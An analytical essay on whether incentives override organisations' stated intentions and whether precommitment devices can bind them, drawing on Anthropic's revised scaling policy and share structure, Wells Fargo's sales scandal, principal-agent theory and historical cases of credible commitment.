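# Whether incentives and precommitment constrain organisations regardless of intent

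## The question and the terms it needs

Most organisations state a purpose, and most of the people who run them probably mean it. But what an organisation does also depends on who funds it, who owns it, what the law requires and what its rivals are doing. Economists, lawyers and students of organisations have long argued over how far these pressures override good intentions, and whether an organisation can commit itself in advance in a way that prevents this. The argument is now important for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because some of them have warned that their products could cause catastrophes and have promised to hold back if that danger arose.

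Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made such a promise in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) undertook to "pause the scaling" of its models whenever their abilities outran its safety measures. Many readers took this as a promise to stop, with some reason, since Anthropic later called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*. After the withdrawal, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview that Futurism quoted that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Dario Amodei was chief executive on both dates. Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to its circumstances: test results too ambiguous to convince outsiders of the danger, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company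 could hardly achieve alone. It did not cite any loss of concern about catastrophe.

### Two claims that sit badly together

People draw two lessons from cases like this. One is the descriptive claim that incentives predict an organisation's conduct better than its stated intentions do. A stated intention is whatever the organisation or its leaders say they aim at in a mission, a pledge or a speech. The claim can be true even if nobody is lying. A sincere chief executive and a cynical one who face the same investors, bills and rivals have much the same options, and if the sincere one picks the expensive option too often, the board can replace them. Because the claim is comparative, a few counterexamples don't refute it, but it would be refuted by steady differences in conduct between organisations with similar incentives and different aims.

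The other lesson is that people can design a structure in advance that holds an organisation to a purpose, whoever is in charge later. This claim requires only that some such structures last once they become burdensome to keep.

Both claims put little weight on the character of whoever is in charge, which is probably why the same people often hold both. But somebody has the power to change the rules that make up a structure, and if incentives always prevail, they also prevail with the people who hold that power. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the board to change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that the company set up to guard its mission. One critic in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has committed to nothing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The same problem applies to the trust, because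 the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Both claims can still be true, but only in a modest form. Incentives include any burden or risk that comes with changing a rule. If a change needs the consent of someone who gains nothing from it, or exposes the directors to a lawsuit, then keeping the rule may be in the organisation's interest. So a structure works, if it works at all, by changing who gains from what. But a penalty that would have deterred a start-up may seem small to a company that investors value at $1.5 trillion, the figure Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gave for Anthropic in November 2026.

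### The terms

An organisation's incentive structure is the pay, funding, ownership, legal duties and competition that make some actions more rewarding than others for it and its members. Competition gets special attention in the case of AI. Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, capital, staff or influence that an organisation expects if it holds back while its rivals do not, and this expectation can change its conduct even if the loss never happens.

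Precommitment is a step taken now that removes a later option or makes it harder to choose, so that a later self or a successor stays on course. The standard example is from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Participants in the dispute over Anthropic's policy also use this example, but it differs from many company policies in that Odysseus could not undo the restraint himself.

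A control right is a legal power to decide or to veto, such as the power to elect directors. In an ordinary company it comes with the shares, so the people who decide also profit, but lawyers can separate control from profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two classes of stock that do this. The trust elects a majority of the board through Class T stock, and a single Class F share gives a company of the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Neither class carries economic rights, but the founders have money in the company by other routes, whereas Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The separation therefore goes much further for the trust than for the founders.

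A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' money, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's filing states that its purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors are legally required to consider that purpose. Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) points out that Google's motto "Don't Be Evil", by contrast, had no legal force, though it appeared in the prospectus for the company's 2004 share sale. But experts told the news agency that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and a duty to weigh three things rarely leaves directors with only one acceptable decision.

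Investors' behaviour gives a rough outside check on how much the duty costs them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of the duty, but Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had set. There may still have been a discount, but the pricing hardly suggests that buyers expected the public purpose to reduce their returns much.

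A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was the first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Frameworks are usually built from if-then commitments: if a model reaches a given capability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer must have specified safeguards in place before work or release continues. A framework may also contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax the commitment under a written condition, often a rival's conduct.

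### Why the companies need so much money

The companies in question are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models. Training such a model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more, so a developer has to reserve computing capacity long before it knows what it will earn from it. Google can pay for much of this from its other businesses, but OpenAI and Anthropic started without any and turned to investors.

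Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure, as Hoffman, Gold and Goswami reported in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion; the two figures presumably cover different things. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which put SpaceX's June sale at $75 billion.

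Mowshowitz notes that when Anthropic filed, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. The financial pressure comes from future bills. In 2023 the company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. A firm with a few hundred million dollars of obligations can plan for that, but the promise is much harder to keep with hundreds of billions, even if nobody at the company has changed their mind about safety.

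### When a constraint counts as binding

A binding constraint is a rule that changes what an organisation does. In every case, from hospitals to AI companies, the test is whether the organisation gave something up to keep the rule and would have acted differently without it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point about Anthropic's public purpose, telling the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

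Expense alone does not show that a commitment constrains a company. When Anthropic launched the policy in 2023, it compared it to the pre-sale safety testing of cars and aircraft, which it said ultimately benefits customers. To the extent that this is true, the company would have paid for some of its safeguards anyway, because customers want them. A trivial change in conduct is not enough either. If a rule changes only which form staff fill in, that change does not show whether the rule would hold if it conflicted with a billion-dollar product launch.

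Suppose that dropping a rule would gain a company an amount *g* and lose it an amount *c* through reduced trust, departing staff and legal trouble. If the company is a single calculating actor, it keeps the rule when *g* is smaller than *c*. Treating it that way is a large simplification, and people who emphasise leadership and culture reject it.

- If *g* is zero or less, the company does what the rule requires whatever *c* is, even if *c* is nothing at all. A promise kept at no cost therefore reveals almost nothing about its strength.
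- If *g* is positive but smaller than *c*, the company keeps the rule and would have dropped it otherwise. Only here does the rule bind.
- If *g* is larger than *c*, the company drops the rule. An observer learns that the temptation exceeded the cost on that occasion. It does not follow that *c* was zero, or that the rule had no effect on smaller temptations earlier.

People often get the last of these wrong. After the February 2026 revision, some outsiders concluded that safety commitments by AI companies were worth nothing, as Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but the evidence doesn't go that far. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, believes that the old version did change what the company did. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) gives the example of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving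 help it should refuse. Karnofsky thinks that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have reached the level of protection it did against jailbreaks on certain dangerous topics. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a shared reason to.

That is one insider's view of what would have happened otherwise, and Karnofsky had argued for dropping the pause promise, so it deserves some caution. It also concerns safeguards that were fairly easy to sustain, and Anthropic itself describes their cost as reasonable. There is no comparable evidence about the pause, the most demanding commitment in the policy. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by describing a situation in which one developer pauses while others continue, and adds that this "has not yet arisen". The company removed the promise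 before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. Its leaders presumably thought keeping the promise would have worse consequences than withdrawing it, but we don't know how they would have acted at the threshold with the old text still in force.

The same episode shows why a clean record of compliance can mislead, since a company that openly amends a rule never breaks it. The relevant measure is therefore the amendment cost, meaning the burden on an organisation of openly changing or dropping a rule. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Many of those changes may well be improvements, but their number suggests that the procedure itself is no great obstacle. A rule that is burdensome to follow can also influence the judgement of whether it has been triggered. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's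 models lacked the capabilities that would have required a slowdown, but denies that the company made any unreasonable call.

### Four answers

Four answers to the whole question are in circulation. Each may be right about some organisations and wrong about others.

The bluntest view is that incentives determine whether an organisation keeps a pledge, and that its leaders' intentions explain little beyond the wording. On this view, Anthropic's pause promise was always going to last only until it threatened the company's position. A commenter on LessWrong called that outcome "completely obvious from day one".

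Those who think precommitment can bind reply that the pause promise was a poor example, because the company's own board could rewrite it. A better device would give the decision to people who gain nothing from the change, or would make the change slow, public and expensive. The voting shares in Anthropic's filing, which carry no right to profits, are an attempt at such a device. To support their case, they need to find devices that held when organisations had strong incentives to break them.

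Karnofsky's defence of the new policy belongs to a third camp, which holds that leaders and culture determine how an organisation behaves. He argues that facts in AI change quickly, that a rigid promise can force a company into an action that no longer helps, and that people who care about the danger do better with ambitious goals they can revise. A company that made its promise only to look good will probably abandon it as soon as it restricts what the company wants to do. If so, the same rule has different effects depending on the intentions of the people who adopt it. Karnofsky concedes a drawback of this view: "with flexibility to do the right thing comes flexibility to do nothing."

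The last answer is that only outside enforcement binds, because only an outsider can hold all the rivals to the same rule and so remove the penalty for going first. Anthropic now says something close to this. Its July 2026 policy describes third-party governance of all relevant frontier developers as likely the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into effect, and Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators. But governments have incentives too. By Anthropic's account, government policy has moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and discussion of safety has made little headway at the federal level in the United States.

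## The view that incentives outweigh intentions

The claim that incentives decide what organisations do need not be an insult to those who run them, though people often take it as one. Economists and management scholars have described several ways in which an organisation full of well-meaning people can depart from its stated purpose, mostly without anyone lying. Some of these explanations fit AI companies much better than others.

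### Markets keep the firms that make money

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit, but managers can rarely know in advance which decision will do that. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that much of economics works without the assumption. Firms that make losses disappear, so the survivors look as though they had aimed at profit, whatever their aims were.

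Alchian imagines travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer who knows where the petrol is can predict this without asking anyone about their plans. The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose wages rise and every employer honestly tells a survey that they won't change the size of their workforce. The firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their competitors, so more of them survive. The average firm ends up using less labour, contrary to what the survey would have led an observer to expect.

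This result is weaker than people sometimes assume. A firm needs positive profits to survive, but these may be far below the maximum. It also has to do better only than its actual rivals, so a firm that makes little effort can win if they make little effort too. Luck also matters, so a long life is poor evidence that a firm's policies were good. Alchian borrows a calculation in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner's lead has gone. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Finally, the prediction is about the whole population of firms, so a particular company can keep an expensive principle for decades if something else, such as a better product, pays for it.

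Selection weakens further when a firm has profits to spare or can't keep any more of them. Henderson's short biography of Alchian describes his later work with Reuben Kessel on companies whose profits are limited. A company already at the limit loses nothing by indulging its managers' tastes, and Alchian and Kessel used this to explain why regulated utilities discriminated against Jews. The same slack would also let managers act on their consciences. Both good and bad intentions should therefore matter most in sheltered or very profitable firms.

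A young AI company is a difficult case for this theory, because it can lose money for years as long as investors cover the losses. During that time, investors decide which companies survive, based on what they expect them to earn.

### Paying for what managers can measure

Other incentives work inside the firm. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 article, gives examples of organisations that hope for one behaviour and reward another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, and companies hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. One insurer gave a 5 percent pay rise to outstanding staff, 4 percent to nearly everyone else and 3 percent to people whose negligence might have got them fired elsewhere. But employees could lose the whole rise for three absences or late arrivals in six months,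 and the company got good attendance.

Kerr's vivid examples prove less than they seem to. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 if they judged a person incapacitated and $125 if they didn't, and 570 of the 598 cases that began and ended in 1993 produced a finding of incapacity. Kerr doesn't report how many of the 598 really were incapacitated, so the figures alone don't show that the fees influenced the findings. Kerr also concedes that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work whatever the formal rewards. Boettger and Greer (1994) replied in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* that organisations often have to serve contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can then be sensible.

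In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) show mathematically how paying for one task can draw effort away from another. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has ten hours a day to divide between getting a model released sooner and testing whether it is safe. The company can measure release speed but has no good measure of safety. If it pays any bonus for speed, however small, each hour moved from testing to release raises the engineer's pay without lengthening the working day, so the engineer spends all ten hours on speed. On a flat salary, the engineer has no financial reason to prefer either task and will split the day evenly if the company asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, flat pay is the best contract in their model, even for an employee who doesn't mind financial risk.

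This engineer has no conscience, so suppose instead that two engineers care about safety. Engineer A values the first hour of safety testing at $100, the second at $90, and so on down to $10 for the tenth. Engineer B cares more and values each hour at $50 more than A does. Each engineer keeps testing as long as the next hour of testing is worth more to them than the bonus for an hour spent on speed.

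| Bonus per hour spent on speed | A's hours on safety | B's hours on safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| $55 | 5 | 10 |
| $105 | 0 | 5 |
| $155 | 0 | 0 |

A company that wants both speed and safety from engineer A has to keep the bonus below $100. Intentions matter at bonuses of $55 and $105, where the two engineers behave differently, but they stop mattering once the bonus is large enough. Much of the disagreement about incentives is about which row of the table describes a given company.

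In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula, the best reward for speed is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are what a little more work on speed and on safety, respectively, are worth to the company. The C terms describe the employee's cost of effort, and their ratio is the amount of safety work that each extra unit of speed work displaces. So the company should pay for speed only to the extent that speed is worth more than the safety it displaces.

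They also suggest splitting the job, so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest for pay that depends less on performance. AI companies do something similar when they set up separate safety teams. The conflict then moves from the engineer's daily work to the decision about whether to release the model, and the outcome depends on how much authority the safety team has over that decision.

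### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is the standard example of measured targets undermining written standards. It had a code of ethics, but it also had sales quotas in its Community Bank, the division that served individuals and small businesses. Management wanted branch staff to "cross-sell", or sell more products to existing customers. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that the bank promoted this strategy to investors between 2012 and 2016 as a key part of its financial success.

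Between 2002 and 2016, Wells Fargo staff opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts. The US Department of Justice said that onerous sales goals and pressure from management had led thousands of employees to break the law. They forged signatures and used customers' identities to open accounts and order cards. According to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, they also moved customers' money into the new accounts and altered contact details so that the bank couldn't reach those customers for satisfaction surveys. The sales goals therefore also distorted surveys that might have revealed the misconduct.

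Wells Fargo did punish cheating. It fired more than 5,300 people over sales practices between 2011 and 2015, according to The Nation Thailand's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*. But staff also expected to lose their jobs if they missed their targets, as one of them told senior executives in 2010. Managers could presumably spot a missed target much more easily than a forged signature.

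In 2020 Wells Fargo admitted responsibility in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* and paid $3 billion to settle the criminal investigation and two parallel civil actions. It had already paid more than $4 billion in fines and penalties since the scandal broke in 2016, according to Business Insurance's *Wells Fargo to pay $3B to US authorities to resolve account probe*. By the time of the agreement, the bank had a new chief executive, and eight of its thirteen independent directors had joined since 2016.

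The division's behaviour could have been predicted from its quotas without looking at its code. But the quotas may not have overridden anyone's good intentions. Paul, Weiss notes that the division's top managers knew about the practices as early as 2002, and knew that the sales goals were making them worse. They may have been getting what they wanted. This possibility is why Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems. The quotas are also a poor predictor of how individuals behaved. Under the same pressure, some employees forged signatures and others wrote to the chief executive's office to complain.

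### Depending on people who can walk away

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik gave the standard account of outside pressure in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argued that an organisation comes to serve whoever controls the resources it can't do without. The dependence is greatest when the resource is vital, the supplier has discretion over who gets it, and there are few alternatives. A frontier developer's need for computing power fits this description closely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that the company's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Managers who know they depend on a supplier in this way will avoid provoking it, even if it gives no orders.

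Shareholders can push a company toward a result that most of them dislike, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called "amoral drift" in 2017. Suppose a shareholder would give up $1,000 to stop a company polluting a river. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $10 more than the market price for this person's shares. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that these shares decide the takeover, the expected benefit of refusing is worth a tenth of a cent to the shareholder, far less than the $10. So the shareholder sells, and so do thousands of others who feel the same way. The board expects this and drops its expensive commitment not to pollute before a bidder appears.

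*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, adapts the idea to AI companies that were then privately held. OpenAI and Anthropic had protected their boards from ordinary shareholders, but they had also given shares to employees and, in OpenAI's case, to a supplier of computing power. The chapter calls these people and firms "superstakeholders". They profit from growth as shareholders do, and OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between two sales of employees' shares about a year apart. They can also cripple the company by leaving, so on this account both companies had guarded against the wrong group.

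The chapter's main example is OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, though it presents its explanation as speculative. The employees who threatened to resign may have been protecting their shares, or they may have wanted to keep a chief executive they liked. Staff who wanted the company to slow down would have the same leverage if enough of them were willing to resign over it.

One proposed fix is to grant employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. Such grants also usually pay out after about three years, while some of the dangers may take decades to appear. Another proposal is for the company to pay staff and suppliers in cash, borrowing on terms that make it pay if it abandons its mission. But few investors want to lend on those terms, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* ultimately recommends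 that citizens who take the risks seriously not leave the matter to companies.

### How the intentions themselves change

Incentives can also change an organisation's intentions by affecting who gets promoted. Suppose half of a company's managers are cautious and launch on time 60 percent of the time, while the other half launch on time 90 percent of the time, and the company promotes anyone with three punctual launches in a row. About 22 percent of the cautious managers qualify and 73 percent of the others, so fewer than one in four of those promoted are cautious. Senior management's intentions shift away from caution, even though no manager has changed their mind and nobody set out to exclude the cautious ones.

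People also persuade themselves to do what their incentives favour. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick described "ethical fading", in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision because they are concentrating on growth or deadlines. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky described pressure at Anthropic to conclude that its models were not yet dangerous enough to require a slowdown, and one would expect ethical fading in that kind of situation.

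If this is right, a leader's sincerity offers little protection, because the leader's beliefs may shift while they stay sincere. This also makes the view hard to test, because when a company's aims match its incentives, an outsider can't easily tell which came first. Hiring can also work in the other direction. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that people who doubt the warnings about AI may choose less careful companies that pay more. The people who believe the warnings would then gather at the careful ones.

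### The argument applied to AI companies

Some AI safety advocates have combined these mechanisms to argue that only profit-maximisers can stay at the frontier. A developer that wants to study dangerous models, attract the best researchers and have influence must build models near the frontier. That takes computing power on a scale that only large technology companies and big investors can fund. These funders will not spend billions on a model that the developer might decline to release for reasons of conscience when they could back a rival instead. So a careful developer has to act like the others or lose its place to them. People who accept this argument expect unusual corporate structures and safety frameworks to last only while they do little harm to profits, and technical safety work to continue wherever it also improves the product.

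Anthropic's $417 billion of future leases shows that a developer needs investors' money, but the argument that it must therefore maximise profit is weaker. Investors want a return that compares well with their alternatives, and a developer with a popular product may be able to offer one and still hold some things back. The buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted a board with a majority chosen by trustees who have no financial stake. They may have expected the trustees never to cost them much, in which case the sale is weak evidence of how they would react to a real sacrifice. A careful company's room to hold back also depends on how closely its rivals follow, which researchers study with formal race models.

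Developers under similar pressure have behaved differently. Meta had as much computing power as almost anyone, but it published no safety framework until some time after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published theirs. It also let anyone download its Llama models, while OpenAI kept its leading models to itself. These differences don't necessarily reflect different values, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising and can afford to give models away. But they do show that the companies had more than one way to compete.

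Experts worry about that competition. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, whose responses placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. The survey is evidence of what experts fear, but it can't settle whether competition overrides a company's stated aims.

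Frimpong's study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It defines "ethics suppression" as formal ethical oversight that has little practical effect on decisions. This differs from "ethics washing", where a company adopts principles mainly for show. Frimpong read governance documents, public statements, journalism and academic work, and coded them for what ethics structures each company had, whether those structures had authority, how strong the competitive pressure was, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what the outcome was.

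Frimpong concludes that the principles and review processes at all four companies had less authority than their visibility suggested. At Google, responsibility for ethics was spread across engineering, legal, policy and product teams, which made disputes harder to resolve. At Meta, oversight tended to react to problems after deployment. Reviews at all four companies had less time as launches sped up. If that is accurate, giving safety work its own team solves the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom identified only if the team can also delay a launch.

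The study is a weak test, though. Frimpong coded everything alone, from public sources and without interviews. He chose companies partly because they had a documented controversy or dispute over ethics and faced strong competitive pressure. Because the study includes no company under weak pressure, it can't show whether competition caused the trouble. The best-known evidence on Google, the departures of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, also predates the current race, which ChatGPT set off. Frimpong finds less visible conflict at Microsoft but still treats it as a sign that good governance doesn't remove the risk, so it is hard to see what a company could have done to count as evidence against the theory.

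A similar problem affects Kerr's examples and Wells Fargo, which became famous because something had gone wrong. Such cases can show how structures fail, but estimating how often they fail requires a sample that includes structures that haven't failed. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, and reports that they do relatively well financially. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that only profit-maximisers last, although most foundation-owned companies have never needed as much capital as AI requires.

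In at least one case, self-appointed guardians of a company's mission overruled its investors. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard describe how this happened at Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever used to own, in an abstract reproduced by LexBlog. They consider the experiment a failure that hurt both the investors and the mission, but the investors' incentives did not decide the outcome.

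## The view that precommitment can bind an organisation

People who believe in precommitment can accept most of the argument that incentives constrain organisations. They argue that people create many incentives on purpose, so an organisation's founders may be able to set in advance the incentives their successors will face. Economists and political scientists developed the theory while thinking about house prices, inflation and kings. It gives fairly precise conditions for precommitment to work, and many company promises don't obviously meet them.

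### Gaining by giving up a choice

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe the buyer would refuse to go higher. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) suggested a way to make the refusal credible. The buyer promises to pay a third party $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. At any higher price the buyer would gain less than $4,000 on the house and owe the third party $5,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or find another buyer. The essay became a chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which made the idea famous.

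The buyer uses this trick at the seller's expense, but the same logic lets people make promises that help both sides. Schelling points out that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A company doesn't want to be sued, but few people would lend it money if they couldn't sue it. Similarly, researchers who are afraid of AI have more reason to join an AI company that can't easily go back on its word.

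Precommitment is difficult because a promise often influences people before the time comes to keep it, which leaves less reason to keep it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, defending them will be the best policy. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the time would cancel the patent, and inventors would stop inventing.

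The main example is inflation. Suppose workers agree their wages expecting stable prices. The government can then cut unemployment from, say, 6 to 5 percent by letting prices rise 2 percent. Workers learn to expect this and ask for higher wages, so the country ends up with 2 percent inflation and 6 percent unemployment. If the government had been unable to let prices rise, unemployment would have been the same, without the inflation.

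Kydland and Prescott stress that none of these governments is stupid or evil, since each makes the best decision it can in its situation. They conclude that rules should be simple enough for everyone to notice a deviation, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that new tax and monetary rules take effect only after two years. The exception for emergencies is awkward, though, because whoever can declare an emergency can escape the rule, and Schelling had already warned that visible loopholes make a commitment less credible.

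A careful AI company could easily end up in the government's position. It uses a safety promise to hire worried researchers and raise money. Once they have joined, the promise has brought most of its benefits, and the company is left mainly with the burden of keeping it. The need to hire and raise money again gives the company some reason to keep its word, but that reason weakens if its success would attract people anyway.

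### Hostages

A company can make a promise more believable by handing over a "hostage", the economists' term for something, usually money or property, that it will lose if it cheats. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) argued that businesses support their dealings with such safeguards, mostly where those dealings involve specialised investments that they can't reverse. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he added that companies protect their contracts mainly through private arrangements of this kind, and less through the courts than lawyers and economists had assumed.

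Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives a simple model. An employer is deciding whether to pay for an employee's training, but the employee might then leave for a better offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying is worth $100,000 to the trained employee and leaving is worth $130,000. The employer foresees this and doesn't offer the training, which leaves both worse off. But if the employee first buys a house near the job, and moving away would cost $40,000, leaving is worth only $90,000, so the employer can safely pay for the training. The house serves as a hostage. In general, a hostage must be worth more to the person who gives it than that person would gain by breaking trust, and here that gain is $30,000.

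In the simplest version of the model, people would willingly put up a hostage of any size, since they never expect to lose it. Raub considers this implausible, partly because things can go wrong by accident, such as the employee falling ill. AI companies have a similar reason not to stake everything on a safety test that could give a false alarm.

Hostages can also be worth less than they seem. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England agreed to give John Marshall time before he had to surrender a castle, and took John's son William as security. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and the means to make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William. He had overestimated both the hostage's worth to John and his own willingness to carry out the threat.

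### When a promise holds

An organisation that wants to escape a promise can break it or change it, and it will presumably choose whichever is cheaper. Let *G* be what it gains by escaping. If it breaks the promise, it faces a loss *L* with probability *q*, so the expected punishment is *q* × *L*. If it changes the promise openly, it pays the amendment cost *A*. The promise holds only if the lower of these two costs is at least as large as the gain:

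min(*qL*, *A*) ≥ *G*

Suppose an AI company has promised not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested it. To use invented figures, the company would gain $500 million by releasing the model early, but would lose $2 billion if it were caught and punished.

| Situation | Gain *G* | Expected punishment *qL* | Amendment cost *A* | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment is unlikely (*q* = 0.1) | $500m | $200m | $1bn | Breaks the promise |
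| Punishment is likelier (*q* = 0.3) | $500m | $600m | $1bn | Keeps it |
| Amendment is easy (*q* = 0.3) | $500m | $600m | $50m | Changes it |
| A rival launches first (*q* = 0.3) | $900m | $600m | $1bn | Breaks it |

When amending the policy costs only $50 million, the size of the punishment, *L*, doesn't matter. If critics raised *L* to $100 billion, the company would still call a board meeting, announce a new policy and release the model.

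The rival's launch is a different problem, because nothing about the promise or the company has changed. The company would now keep its promise only if the probability of punishment were at least 0.45. A commitment device that was strong enough when the founders set it up can therefore become too weak because of someone else's decision.

The formula leaves out a good deal. A company can't lose more than it has, which limits *L*. It can also claim that a model isn't dangerous enough to trigger the promise. This is in effect a breach with a low *q*, because outsiders find it hard to prove that the claim was dishonest.

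### Can a group tie its own hands?

Many writers have compared constitutions to the ropes that held Ulysses. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who instruct their judges to disregard royal commands that break the law.

Jon Elster did much to popularise the comparison, but later came to think he had taken it too seriously. In *Ulises revisitado*, a Spanish translation of his essay criticising his earlier work, he cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster considers this extreme but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are mainly acts of self-restraint. For example, the French constitution of 1791 barred the king, who had no say in the matter, from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. Similarly, 51 percent of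 an assembly might protect property rights with a clause that only a two-thirds majority can remove, because they expect to lose their majority soon.

Elster also points out that a society, unlike Ulysses, usually has nobody outside it to enforce its precommitments, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. India's parliament, for example, regularly amended the constitution after the Supreme Court struck down laws as unconstitutional.

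These doubts weaken the case for binding companies less than they might appear to. Courts and governments have authority over a company, so outsiders can enforce its commitments. The claim about organisations also doesn't require anyone to bind themselves. If a company's founders restrict a later board that would rather be free, the restriction is working as they intended. Seip's remark may even be useful advice, because a restraint is more likely to last if the person it restrains doesn't control it.

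Precommitment leaves open whose judgement deserves protection. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story, the Sirens have obviously affected his judgement, but a board that wants to change its founders' rule may have given in to temptation or may know more than they did.

### The English Crown after 1688

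The best-known case of a ruler becoming bound is England after the Glorious Revolution, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) asked why people then became so much more willing to lend to the government. Earlier kings had been unreliable borrowers. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to repay the loan and demanded a renewal. The lenders did not get their money back until 1628.

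A king who hopes to borrow again has some incentive to repay. But this incentive tends to fail in a major war, because a king who might lose his throne this year cares little about his credit in ten years. It can also fail when a better source of money appears. Edward I seized the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale.

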